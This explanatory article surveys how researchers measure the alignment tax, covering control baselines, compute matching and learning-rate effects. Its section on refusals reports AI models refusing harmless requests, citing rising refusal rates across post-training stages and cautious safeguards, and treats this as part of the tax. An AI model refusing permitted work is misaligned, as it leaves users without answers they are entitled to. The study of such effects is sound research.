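# How to estimate the alignment tax fairly: control conditions and protocol design

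## What the alignment tax is and how it is usually measured

The alignment tax is the capability that an AI model loses because its developers trained it to behave as people intend, which includes being helpful and honest and refusing dangerous requests. If a language model solves fewer maths problems after such training than it would have solved without it, the difference is the tax. Researchers often call this a "safety tax" when the training concerns safety alone. Companies have little reason to adopt an alignment method that makes their products worse, so overestimating the tax can put developers off a method that barely reduces capability. Underestimating it hides a real loss.

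The earliest use of *alignment tax* that Wiktionary records is in a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea in experiments on language models, comparing scores with and without a prompt that demonstrated good conduct.

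### How developers train a language model

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but tends to continue a text rather than answer a question. Post-training is everything developers do to the base model afterwards to make it useful for some purpose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes far less computing power than pretraining but a lot of human labour. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models built at the Allen Institute for AI. For the version with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, also called weights), base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

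Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers written by people or another model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from human judgements of which answers are better. Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model. It trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point.

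All of these methods can be used to improve capabilities as well as alignment. SFT can teach a model chemistry as well as teach it to refuse requests for weapons. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a widely used variant in which a program checks whether a maths answer is right or code works, is used mainly to make models more capable. A single post-training run often combines both aims, which is a large part of why the tax is hard to isolate.

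Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for such training by freezing the original weights and training a small number of added ones. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, used LoRA to train 1.57 million weights in a model of 4.66 billion, or 0.034 per cent of the total.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in a training run. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training examples. Repeating the run with several seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. For example, MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as a required format, and AIME 2024 consists of problems from an American mathematics competition for school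 students.

### Score before minus score after

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, separates three meanings of the term. A performance tax is how much worse an aligned model performs than an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the money and effort spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who give feedback. For InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of OpenAI's GPT-3, Leike roughly guessed that this was 5 to 20 per cent of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between finishing a pretrained model and having one aligned well enough to release. This was about nine months for GPT-3, and about three once OpenAI could reuse its code and data. From here on, "alignment tax" means only the performance tax.

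To put a number on it, researchers usually run a set of benchmarks on the model before alignment training, run the same set afterwards and subtract. A model that scores 70 before and 66 after has a tax of 4 points, and a negative figure means that the score went up. This before-and-after estimate is still the working definition in the research of 2026. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, who propose a way to stop safety training from disturbing other abilities, define the tax by a formula that, in simpler notation, reads

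$$T = S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}$$

Here $T$ is the tax, $S_{\text{before}}$ is the pretrained model's score on a set of general benchmarks, and $S_{\text{after}}$ is the score on the same set after safety training. The experiments do not quite match this definition, because they start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through their developers' post-training. The subtraction therefore gives the effect of a further round of safety training. It excludes any capability lost in the original post-training, because that loss is already present in both scores.

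Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, use the same subtraction with a plain average over several benchmarks, and call the result catastrophic forgetting. Their experiments also show how much the measured loss depends on the training recipe. They sorted preference pairs into four groups by the difference in length between the preferred and the rejected answer, then trained on each group separately, using DPO every time. The loss ranged from 0.38 to 1.77 points across the groups.

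Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the safety tax on reasoning as the drop from the base model's reasoning score, and set it to zero whenever the score rises. They write that this definition "directly attributes the reasoning degradation to the safety-alignment process", but that attribution is an assumption, because subtracting one score from another can't show what caused the drop. Setting gains to zero also biases the average upward. If safety training changed nothing and the measured difference varied around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average tax would still be about 0.8 points, because drops would count in full and gains would count as zero. The paper uses a better comparison when it analyses a single training step. There, it takes the loss relative to a step on reasoning data alone, so the two resulting models differ only in the safety component.

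Leike suggested measuring the tax as the extra computing power the aligned model needs, when it is used, to recover its lost performance. If it has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, the tax is 100 per cent. This is a more natural way to measure the loss, but it still requires a comparison with an unaligned model, so the choice of that model matters just as much.

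The before-and-after estimate is appealing because it needs only two rounds of testing and no additional training, and it correctly shows whether the model's score fell. However, it doesn't establish whether alignment caused the drop.

### Other reasons for a change in score

Sun, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the interference they study is only one source of the tax, and name optimizer settings and benchmark sensitivity among the others. Several of these other sources can lower scores even without alignment. Ideally, the aligned model would be compared with a model whose developers had done everything else but left out the alignment. The before-and-after estimate uses the starting checkpoint in place of that model.

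Almost any further training can make a model worse at something it used to do well, which researchers call forgetting. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. The models were fine-tuned for mathematics, coding or estimating the nutritional content of meals, not for alignment. On average, the eight maths models rose from 11.3 to 56.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and fell from 71.3 to 52.7 per cent on IFEval. If the training data had consisted of refusals and the IFEval scores had changed in the same way, the whole 18.6-point drop would have counted as alignment tax under the usual formula.

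Losses on that scale are probably not typical. Tang and colleagues found an average fall of 33.2 points across all their tests of general capability, but the models were narrow specialists. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) examined almost 30 combinations of model and training that reflect common practice, and mostly found low to moderate forgetting. Even moderate forgetting is a problem for the estimate, though, when the tax itself is only a few points.

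Some of the loss may also come from a badly chosen learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to use software tools and compared two configurations, averaging each over three seeds. The one with the lower learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples per step) scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier capabilities. Choosing by tool-use score alone would have selected the configuration that lost more of those capabilities. A team that tunes its safety training only for safety scores runs the same risk. The resulting model is less capable for its users, but a better setting would have avoided most of the loss, so it is poor evidence of how much capability a model must lose to be aligned.

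Other drops appear because the scoring program marks correct answers as wrong. Yuan trained a small model with DPO on preferences about financial filings and tested, among other things, whether it could extract details such as the section of a filing. Partway through training, measured accuracy fell to 0.616 because the scoring program required an exact match and the model had shifted between writing "Item 1" and "1". When Yuan counted the two as the same answer, accuracy was 0.988. However, on a task that required choosing one of five labels, the final model was about 30 points worse even under the corrected scoring. Length can cause similar problems. In most of Yuan's training pairs, the preferred answer was around 200 words long and the rejected one about half that. A model that has learned to write long responses may reach a benchmark's output limit before it gives its answer.

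Chance alone can also move a score. Harmon and colleagues describe two models that guess blindly on questions with two options. On a quarter of the questions, the first will be right and the second wrong, which looks like forgetting although neither model knew anything. These flips mostly cancel against flips in the other direction in the average score, but not exactly. On a test of 100 such questions, the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of about 7 points. Real models guess on only some questions and real benchmarks are often longer, so the noise is usually smaller, but a reported tax of 1 or 2 points can still easily fall within it.

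The problems described so far can create an apparent tax or exaggerate a real one. Comparing a model with its starting checkpoint can also hide a tax, because other training might have raised the score. Ettinger and colleagues report gains at each stage of post-training for their reasoning model, and the maths models that Tang and colleagues tested gained almost 45 points on AIME. Suppose a developer repeated that maths training with safety data mixed in and the model reached 45 per cent instead of 56. The before-and-after estimate would show a gain of about 34 points, or a negative tax, even though the model scored 11 points lower than it would have without the safety data. The usual estimate is therefore not a cautious upper limit, and a paper that finds no drop has not shown that there was no alignment tax.

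Part of such a gain may come from easier access to existing knowledge rather than from new ability. Base models often need carefully worded prompts to draw out their knowledge, and Harmon and colleagues think the improvements they saw after instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to plain requests, probably reflect this easier access. A fair comparison therefore requires equally good prompts, chat templates (the fixed markup that separates the user's turns from the model's) and elicitation effort (the work of getting a model's best performance) for all models. The comparisons that follow assume this.

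## Choosing what the aligned model is compared with

An alignment tax is a difference between two models, so the figure depends on the comparison model as much as on the aligned one. Two papers can report different taxes for the same method without contradicting each other if they address different questions. Researchers should therefore choose their question before they train anything, and four questions cover most purposes.

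| Question | Comparison model | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did this training stage change? | Starting checkpoint: the model as it was before the stage | A customer choosing between the old and new versions; a regulator recording a change |
| What did the alignment content change? | Placebo fine-tune: the same settings and data of the same size and form, without the alignment content | A researcher studying an alignment method; a regulator asking what caused a change |
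| What would the same pipeline have produced without alignment? | Capability-only control: the same post-training without its alignment data or alignment reward | A developer deciding whether to include alignment training |
| What did the developer give up? | The best alternative use of the same compute | A developer dividing up a budget |

In each case the tax is the expected score of the comparison model minus the expected score of the aligned model:

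$$T_C = E[S_C] - E[S_A]$$

Here $S_C$ is the comparison model's score, $S_A$ is the aligned model's score, and $E$ is the average over training runs that differ only in their seeds and over the randomness in the models' answers. The starting checkpoint is a single finished model, so its average covers only the randomness in its answers. Without the averaging, the formula would describe two particular runs, and one of them may have scored high by chance.

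The starting checkpoint is a suitable comparison for anyone choosing between two versions of a model. A company whose product runs on last month's model wants to know whether the new one does worse at its tasks, and the reason hardly matters. A regulator often needs to know the reason too. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) write in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that the EU's AI Act, state laws in the US and Chinese regulations require providers to document causal chains when they substantially modify a system. They want explanations of such changes to use placebo controls, which separate the effect of an intervention from the drift that any training produces. They discuss behaviour changes in general, but the same reasoning applies to a drop in capability.

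*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses placebo fine-tunes as controls to study emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave much more widely. Each model that received the harmful training has a matched control with the same configuration and seed, and only the responses in the training data differ. The paper's argument is that any capability loss from training should be similar in both models, so the larger change in behaviour must come from the content of the responses. The same design can be used to study the alignment tax, but without assuming that the capability loss is similar, because that is what the study is meant to test.

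A placebo is less useful to a developer, since nobody would release a model trained on neutral filler. The realistic alternative is a model trained with the same pipeline but without the alignment data. This is also the better comparison for questions about competition. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that customers who care about a capability will move to a competitor whose model is less aligned but better at it. That competitor has presumably done its own post-training, so the starting checkpoint would be a poor stand-in for its model.

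Leaving out alignment training also frees up compute, which the developer could use for, say, more maths training. To account for this, the aligned model can be compared with the model that the best alternative use of that compute would produce. The tax is then what economists call an opportunity cost. Nobody can try every alternative, but researchers can train a baseline on ordinary data with the same amount of compute. This gives a lower bound on the tax, because some untried recipe might have scored higher.

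### Splitting the before-and-after loss

With a placebo fine-tune, researchers can divide the usual before-and-after loss into two parts. Write $S_0$ for the expected score of the starting checkpoint, $S_P$ for that of the placebo and $S_A$ for that of the aligned model. Adding and subtracting $S_P$ gives

$$S_0 - S_A = (S_0 - S_P) + (S_P - S_A)$$

The first bracket is the loss from fine-tuning of this kind whatever the content, and the second is the loss from the alignment content.

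Suppose a developer's post-training mixes alignment examples with ordinary maths and coding data. The starting checkpoint scores 70.0 and the aligned model scores 66.0 (all scores here are invented). A placebo fine-tune, which replaces the alignment examples with neutral ones, scores 67.5. A capability-only control, which drops the alignment examples without replacing them, scores 71.0.

The before-and-after loss is 4.0 points, of which 2.5 are generic (70.0 − 67.5) and 1.5 are due to the alignment content (67.5 − 66.0). Against the capability-only control, the loss is 5.0 points, because the maths and coding data alone would have raised the score by a point. A paper could therefore correctly report a tax of 1.5, 4.0 or 5.0 points for the same aligned model, depending on the comparison.

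The developer can use the same placebo to split the 5.0 points. Adding that many extra examples of any kind lowers the score by 3.5 points (71.0 − 67.5), and the content of the alignment examples lowers it by the remaining 1.5. The split is useful because a lower learning rate might recover some of the 3.5 points, while recovering the 1.5 probably requires different alignment data.

The equation holds for any placebo, but the second bracket measures the effect of alignment only if the placebo's content is neutral. If the filler included useful practice for the benchmarks and the placebo scored 68.5 instead, the apparent loss from the alignment content would rise from 1.5 to 2.5 points, although the alignment data had not changed. Either bracket can also be negative. A placebo score of 65.0 would mean that the alignment content had protected the model from some of the generic loss.

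### Whether the tax can be negative

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported "alignment bonuses" in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained models of various sizes with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, then compared their average scores on seven standard benchmarks with those of the raw pretrained models. Small models scored lower after RLHF. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher when the prompt contained only the question, and about the same when it also contained worked examples. The team's answer to whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models was "an almost-categorical no".

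Some alignment researchers think the field should look for negative taxes, where a safety technique also makes models more capable, because companies would adopt such techniques for commercial reasons. They point to RLHF, which the leading developers all adopted, and to GPT-4, which is more useful and better behaved than its base model.

Critics object that this kind of post-training teaches a model both to answer requests, which makes it more useful and arguably more dangerous, and to decline dangerous ones, which makes it less dangerous and slightly less useful. If alignment gets the credit for both, the usefulness gained by answering hides the usefulness lost by declining. The critics expect that the model would have been at least as capable if the human raters had rewarded helpfulness alone, so they regard zero as the lowest possible tax. Supporters of the negative tax reply that this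 is partly a quarrel over definitions, and that a technique invented for safety could still be among the most cost-effective ways to improve some capability.

The right comparison model depends on how alignment is defined. Askell and colleagues call a model aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Under that definition, training for helpfulness is part of alignment, so the comparison model must lack that training. If alignment means only harmlessness, the comparison should be with a helpful-only model, which has learned to help but not to refuse harmful requests. In an invented example, a raw model scores 60, a helpful-only model 68, and a helpful and harmless model 66. The tax is −6 points under the broad definition and +2 under the narrow one.

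Helpfulness and harmlessness are worth keeping apart because they can conflict. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on comparisons about helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. The conflict affected larger models less. Raising the weight on harmlessness tenfold reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 per cent in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 per cent in one with 52 billion. These figures describe how well the reward models predicted human preferences, so they aren't themselves an alignment tax.

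The bonus Bai and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that RLHF as a whole did not reduce their large models' benchmark performance. It doesn't show that the harmlessness training caused no loss, because the raw models lacked the helpfulness training as well. Some of the bonus may also reflect easier access to knowledge the models already had, since it disappeared when the prompt included worked examples that showed the raw models what to do.

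The critics are right that the tax can't be negative on average in one comparison, where the baseline is the best use of the compute and that means the best of all possible recipes, including the aligned one. No aligned model can beat that baseline on average, because any technique that raised capability would become part of the best recipe. Against a starting checkpoint, a placebo or a helpful-only model, the tax could be negative, and experiments have to settle its sign.

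### Refusals and short answers

Safety training is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, so those refusals count toward the safety gain. Refusals of harmless requests are harder to classify. Leike counts them as part of the tax, and gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose cautious safeguards made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Even if the model knows the answer, a refusal leaves the user without it.

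Refusals can be left out of the tax on the grounds that they don't show a loss of ability. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models on questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, scoring each answer by its closeness to the average human response. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9.3 to 18.6 to 35.7 per cent over three successive stages of post-training. The accuracy of the answers it still gave went from 0.599 to 0.670 to 0.667, where 1 is a perfect match. Across the models, the probabilities assigned to the possible answers at the moment of refusing were closer to the survey results (0.718) than the answers the models gave freely (0.690).

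This supports the view that the knowledge was still there, but the evidence is limited. The models refused some questions and answered others, so the two accuracy figures come from different questions. The sensitive group had only 29 questions, and the average gap did not hold when the researchers expanded the group to 222.

Benchmark designers have chosen opposite rules for scoring refusals. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts every refusal as a wrong answer, even when the researchers had removed an image and the model correctly replied that the figure was missing, a reply many people would call honest. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests whether models can carry out simulated attacks on computer systems, reruns refused tasks and does not count the refusals as capability failures. This rule made little difference because there were only 6 refusals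 in 648 runs of the stages that involved producing an attack.

The rule for handling refusals can also change a score drastically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by the evaluation company Vals AI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18 per cent when an older model answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56 per cent when refusals counted as failures. Alignment training did not cause this gap of almost 38 points, though someone who saw only the scores could easily have thought it did. The refusals came from separate classifiers that screened prompts before they reached the model. The gap could therefore change without the model being retrained. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut the number of biology-related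 queries passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent.

It is better to report refusals and accuracy separately and let readers combine them. If a model refuses a share $r$ of harmless questions and answers a share $a$ of the rest correctly, its score with refusals counted as wrong is $(1-r)a$. A comparison model that answers every question and gets 80 per cent right scores 80 per cent. An aligned model that refuses a tenth of the questions and is equally accurate on the rest scores 72 per cent, and the 8-point loss comes entirely from refusals. The accuracy figures should cover the same questions for both models. Otherwise a model that refuses the hardest questions will look more accurate than it is.

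Ordinary benchmarks may contain too few sensitive questions for refusals to affect the scores. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) changed the wording of refusals in safety-training data to reduce false refusals, and found negligible differences on six general benchmarks. An alignment tax calculated from those six benchmarks would therefore be almost the same however often the models refused harmless requests elsewhere. An evaluation such as the one in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is better suited to measuring false refusals, because it scores how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones.

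Alignment training may also shorten a model's answers, and this may be intended, since Askell and colleagues include conciseness in their description of helpfulness. If a shorter answer is still correct, the model has lost nothing. If the model skips working that it needs to reach the right answer, users get worse results under normal settings, and the developer's estimate should include that loss. A researcher who wants to know whether the ability itself has gone should also test both models with an instruction to show their working. If the gap between their scores closes, the training changed the model's habits more than its abilities.

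### Measuring the tax in computing power

A model that writes shorter answers also uses less computing power, which a comparison of scores ignores. Leike's unit, the extra compute the aligned model needs to catch up, takes this into account. If the comparison model reaches a certain score with compute $C$ and the aligned model with compute $C'$, the tax is

$$\left(\frac{C'}{C} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

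Suppose the comparison model solves each problem 64 per cent of the time and the aligned model 40 per cent of the time, and a program can check the answers using negligible compute. With two independent tries, the aligned model fails both with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so it succeeds 64 per cent of the time. It therefore matches the comparison model using twice the compute, a tax of 100 per cent. If it needed four tries on a tenth of the tasks and one on the rest, it would average 1.3 tries per task, a tax of 30 per cent. Leike gives 40 per cent for this case, but that figure includes the first try, which the comparison model also needs.

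This unit converts easily into money, which helps show when a tax matters. Leike thinks that even 10 per cent might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but much larger taxes could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research. If that research would otherwise cost 1 per cent as much as developing the next AI system, a tax of 1,000 per cent raises its cost to only 11 per cent of the development cost. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) similarly measures a "monitorability tax", the extra compute that a smaller, more easily monitored model needs to match a larger one by reasoning for longer.

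The difficulty is that more compute doesn't always restore the score. The standard formula for the chance of solving a problem within $k$ tries, as given in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), is

$$\text{pass@}k = E_x\left[1 - (1 - p(x))^k\right]$$

where $p(x)$ is the chance of solving problem $x$ in one try and $E_x$ is the average over problems. If $p(x)$ is 0.4 for every problem, extra tries help a lot. If the model always solves 40 per cent of the problems and never solves the others, its average for one try is also 40 per cent, but no number of tries will raise it. A model that refuses a question every time has the same problem.

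Both patterns occur in practice. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), 10,000 tries raised the success rate of the small model Gemma-2B on programming contest problems from 0.02 to 7.1 per cent. Pythia models solved none of the problems even with 10,000 tries.

Training can also make a model more likely to solve a problem on its first try but less likely to solve it in many tries. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared one try with 1,024 and found this to be the most common pattern after reinforcement learning, especially in mathematics. There were exceptions, such as a model trained on maths that improved on one puzzle task from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one try and from 34.0 to 51.0 per cent with 1,024. These experiments concerned reasoning, but alignment training may well have a similar effect. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites earlier findings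 that RLHF makes a model's outputs much less varied, and extra tries help less when they are similar.

The sign of the tax can therefore depend on the number of tries. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) tested models at 256 tries. At 1.7 billion parameters, the base model solved 51.2 per cent of problems, while two versions trained with reinforcement learning solved 48.3 and 47.5 per cent. At 4 billion parameters, the trained models did at least as well as the base model, but output limits also complicate this comparison because 21.6 per cent of the base model's responses ran past the length limit, compared with 1.2 per cent for one of the trained models.

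A study that uses Leike's unit should therefore report both models' scores at several compute budgets, with a length limit that rarely cuts off either model's answers. It also has to count the compute used to choose among the answers when no program can check them. If the aligned model never catches up within the budgets tested, the tax in compute is unknown, and the study should report the remaining gap at the largest budget.

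## A baseline trained with the same compute

A matched-compute baseline is a control model that gets as much further training as the aligned model, but on ordinary data. Researchers start two copies from the same checkpoint. One gets the alignment training, and the other trains on ordinary data until it has used the same amount of compute. Both use the same optimizer and batch size, and their learning rates are tuned with equal care. The researchers then test both copies under the same conditions and subtract the aligned model's score from the baseline's. If any further training would cause some forgetting, that forgetting lowers both scores, so the subtraction largely removes its effect.

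"Ordinary data" can mean pretraining text or the developer's standard post-training mix. Pretraining text is the natural choice when the alignment data goes into pretraining. The standard mix is better for a model that already answers questions, because raw web text may make the model less likely to answer in the requested format. That would lower the baseline's scores and make the tax look too small.

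The ordinary data should also be broad. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of reasoning problems with no alignment content. The model's scores fell in all 14 subject areas of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by between 0.12 per cent (business) and 11.97 per cent (engineering). Against a baseline trained only on LIMO, almost any alignment method would seem to have no alignment tax in engineering.

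### What to match

Researchers call each training condition in an experiment an arm. Two arms can have "the same amount of training" in several senses, and arms that match on one measure usually differ on another.

| Quantity held equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Examples | Their length, and so the number of tokens and the compute |
| Optimizer steps (updates to the weights) | How much text each update uses and how far it moves the weights |
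| Tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) | The compute per token, which depends on the training method |
| Arithmetic operations | The number of tokens and updates |
| Learning-rate schedule | How well the schedule suits each arm's data |
| Distance from the starting model | The amount of training; the match can also cancel part of the tax |

Matching the number of examples is easy but often misleading, because refusals tend to be short. If 10,000 refusals average 50 tokens and 10,000 ordinary answers average 500, the control trains on ten times as much text and may forget more for that reason alone. Matching tokens solves this problem if both arms use the same training method. Developers often train only on the answers, not the prompts, so researchers should report both the tokens the model processes and the tokens it is trained on.

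The best default is to match the baseline on arithmetic operations, because it then represents what the developer could have done with the same computing power. If this gives the control a third more tokens at the same batch size, it takes a third more steps, and its learning-rate schedule should be lengthened to match so that both arms finish at the same low rate. A shorter run of the control, matched on tokens, can show whether the result depends on matching operations instead.

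### Counting the operations

Supervised training costs about 6 operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the cost is 2. The backward pass works out how the error depends on each layer's inputs and on each weight. Each of those calculations costs about as much as the forward pass, which adds 4. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training data, the total is

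$$C_{\text{SFT}} \approx 6ND$$

This leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, which is small for large models and short texts. DPO also runs the frozen reference model over every token. That takes only a forward pass, so it adds 2:

$$C_{\text{DPO}} \approx 8ND$$

A supervised control with the same compute as DPO trains on 8/6 as many tokens, or a third more. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 100 million tokens of preference data, DPO takes about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, enough for supervised training on 133 million tokens. The token count must include both answers in each pair, and the prompt twice, because the model normally processes it once with each answer. A 200-token prompt with two 300-token answers therefore counts as 1,000 tokens.

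The ratio depends on the set-up. Some developers compute the reference model's outputs once and reuse them. Over three passes through the data, DPO then takes 3 × 6 + 2 = 20 operations per parameter for each token in the dataset, compared with 18 for supervised training, so the control needs only 11 per cent more tokens. The gap is wider with LoRA. Because the original weights are frozen, the backward pass skips most of the calculations for individual weights, and supervised training takes about 4 operations instead of 6. DPO with LoRA takes about 6, so a control that also uses LoRA needs about 50 per cent more tokens.

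In reinforcement learning, the model also generates the text it trains on, which takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. If RLHF uses a reward model and a reference model that are both as large as the model in training, each adds 2 and the update adds 6, for a total of about 12, twice the compute of supervised training. If a program checks the answers instead and there is no reference model, the total is about 8. A recipe that generates eight answers of equal length and trains only on the best uses 8 × 2 + 6 = 22 operations per parameter for each token it trains on, not counting the compute for scoring.

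Arms trained for the same number of steps can use different amounts of compute, because answers can get longer or shorter during training. If a reward for good behaviour makes one arm's answers a fifth shorter, that arm uses roughly a fifth less compute in the same number of steps. Researchers should record the operations each arm uses and compare the arms when the totals are equal. The cost in money can still differ, because generating text one token at a time uses chips less efficiently than training on finished text.

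A model aligned with reinforcement learning should have a baseline trained with reinforcement learning too, because the training method affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, using both reinforcement learning and supervised training, with dozens of settings for each. As the models trained with reinforcement learning got better at the new task, their scores on earlier benchmarks hardly changed. Models that reached similar performance through supervised training lost much more. A supervised baseline could therefore hide a real tax, because it would lose capabilities that reinforcement learning preserves.

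### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this difference to how far each method moves the model from its starting point. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every answer:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = E_{x}\,E_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the new task, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained model, and $y$ is an answer drawn from the starting model. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the divergence small because it reinforces answers the model already sometimes gives. Supervised examples can train a model to give answers it would almost never have given before.

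To test this explanation, they trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a 4, so there were many ways to solve the task. When they plotted how much the network forgot of an earlier task, recognising clothing, against KL divergence, the results followed a single curve whichever training method they used, with an R² of 0.96 (1 is a perfect fit). Measures of how much the weights had changed predicted forgetting much less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58. When they chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs, the network forgot even less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning.

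The relationship between divergence and forgetting is weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues report an R² of 0.71 for theirs. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 across several models, methods and datasets, which would be an R² of about 0.27 in a straight-line fit.

It is useful to report how far each arm moves from the starting model, but the arms shouldn't be matched on that distance for the main estimate. If alignment data moves a model further than ordinary data does, and the extra movement reduces its capability, that loss is part of the tax. A control trained until it had moved equally far could lose the same amount of capability, and the two losses would cancel out in the comparison. Distance is also hard to compare across datasets, because the same divergence on requests for weapons and on maths problems doesn't represent the same amount of change.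 Researchers can avoid this by measuring both arms on one shared set of prompts. A distance-matched control is still worth training as an extra arm, to test whether alignment training reduces capability more than other training that changes the model as much.

### Raising the learning rate on a finished model

In pretraining, developers usually raise the learning rate at the start and then lower it gradually, often to a tenth of its peak. If they later continue training on a large scale, they often raise it again so that the model learns efficiently from the new data. This "re-warming" can make the model worse even if the data stays the same.

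Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, took a 410-million-parameter model already trained on the Pile, a large collection of text, and trained it on another 50 billion tokens of the Pile. When they re-warmed the learning rate, the model's loss on held-out Pile text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) rose and did not seem to recover fully.

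*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) compared the effect of re-warming the learning rate with that of new data. With a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.1 when training continued on the Pile, and by up to 0.35 when it switched to another dataset, SlimPajama. At twice that learning rate, the increases were 0.2 and 0.45. Re-warming alone therefore raised the loss 29 to 44 per cent as much as re-warming and new data together.

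A before-and-after estimate would count the damage from re-warming the learning rate as alignment tax. Using a baseline avoids this if the baseline's learning rate rises to the same peak. Researchers should compare the two arms only after both have finished their schedules, because the damage is greatest soon after re-warming. It is probably much smaller in ordinary fine-tuning, where learning rates are often tens or hundreds of times lower.

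Developers who control pretraining may be able to avoid re-warming the learning rate. Ibrahim and colleagues tested schedules that hold the rate constant for most of training and lower it only in a short final phase. With such a schedule, both arms can branch off before the rate drops. Forgetting was negligible in these tests, but they used a small model and new data of the same kind as the old.

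The same experiments show why both arms need the same share of pretraining data. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama raised its loss on the Pile from 1.75 to 1.98. When 5 per cent of those tokens came from the Pile instead, the loss rose only to 1.79, with no extra compute. Ibrahim and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but the difference is large. If the control's ordinary data includes pretraining text and the aligned arm's data doesn't, the aligned arm lacks a protection against forgetting that it could easily have had.

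### Tuning every arm equally

Even within the range used for fine-tuning, the learning rate can matter more than the tax itself. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on medical calculations and measured their general capability with tests of instruction following, school maths and programming.

| Learning rate | Medical calculations | General capability |
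|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.4% | 69.2% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.8% | 38.1% |

The higher rate gained 2.4 points on the medical task and lost about 31 points of general capability. A team that used the higher rate for its aligned arm and the lower one for its control could measure a tax of about 31 points even if the data in both arms were identical.

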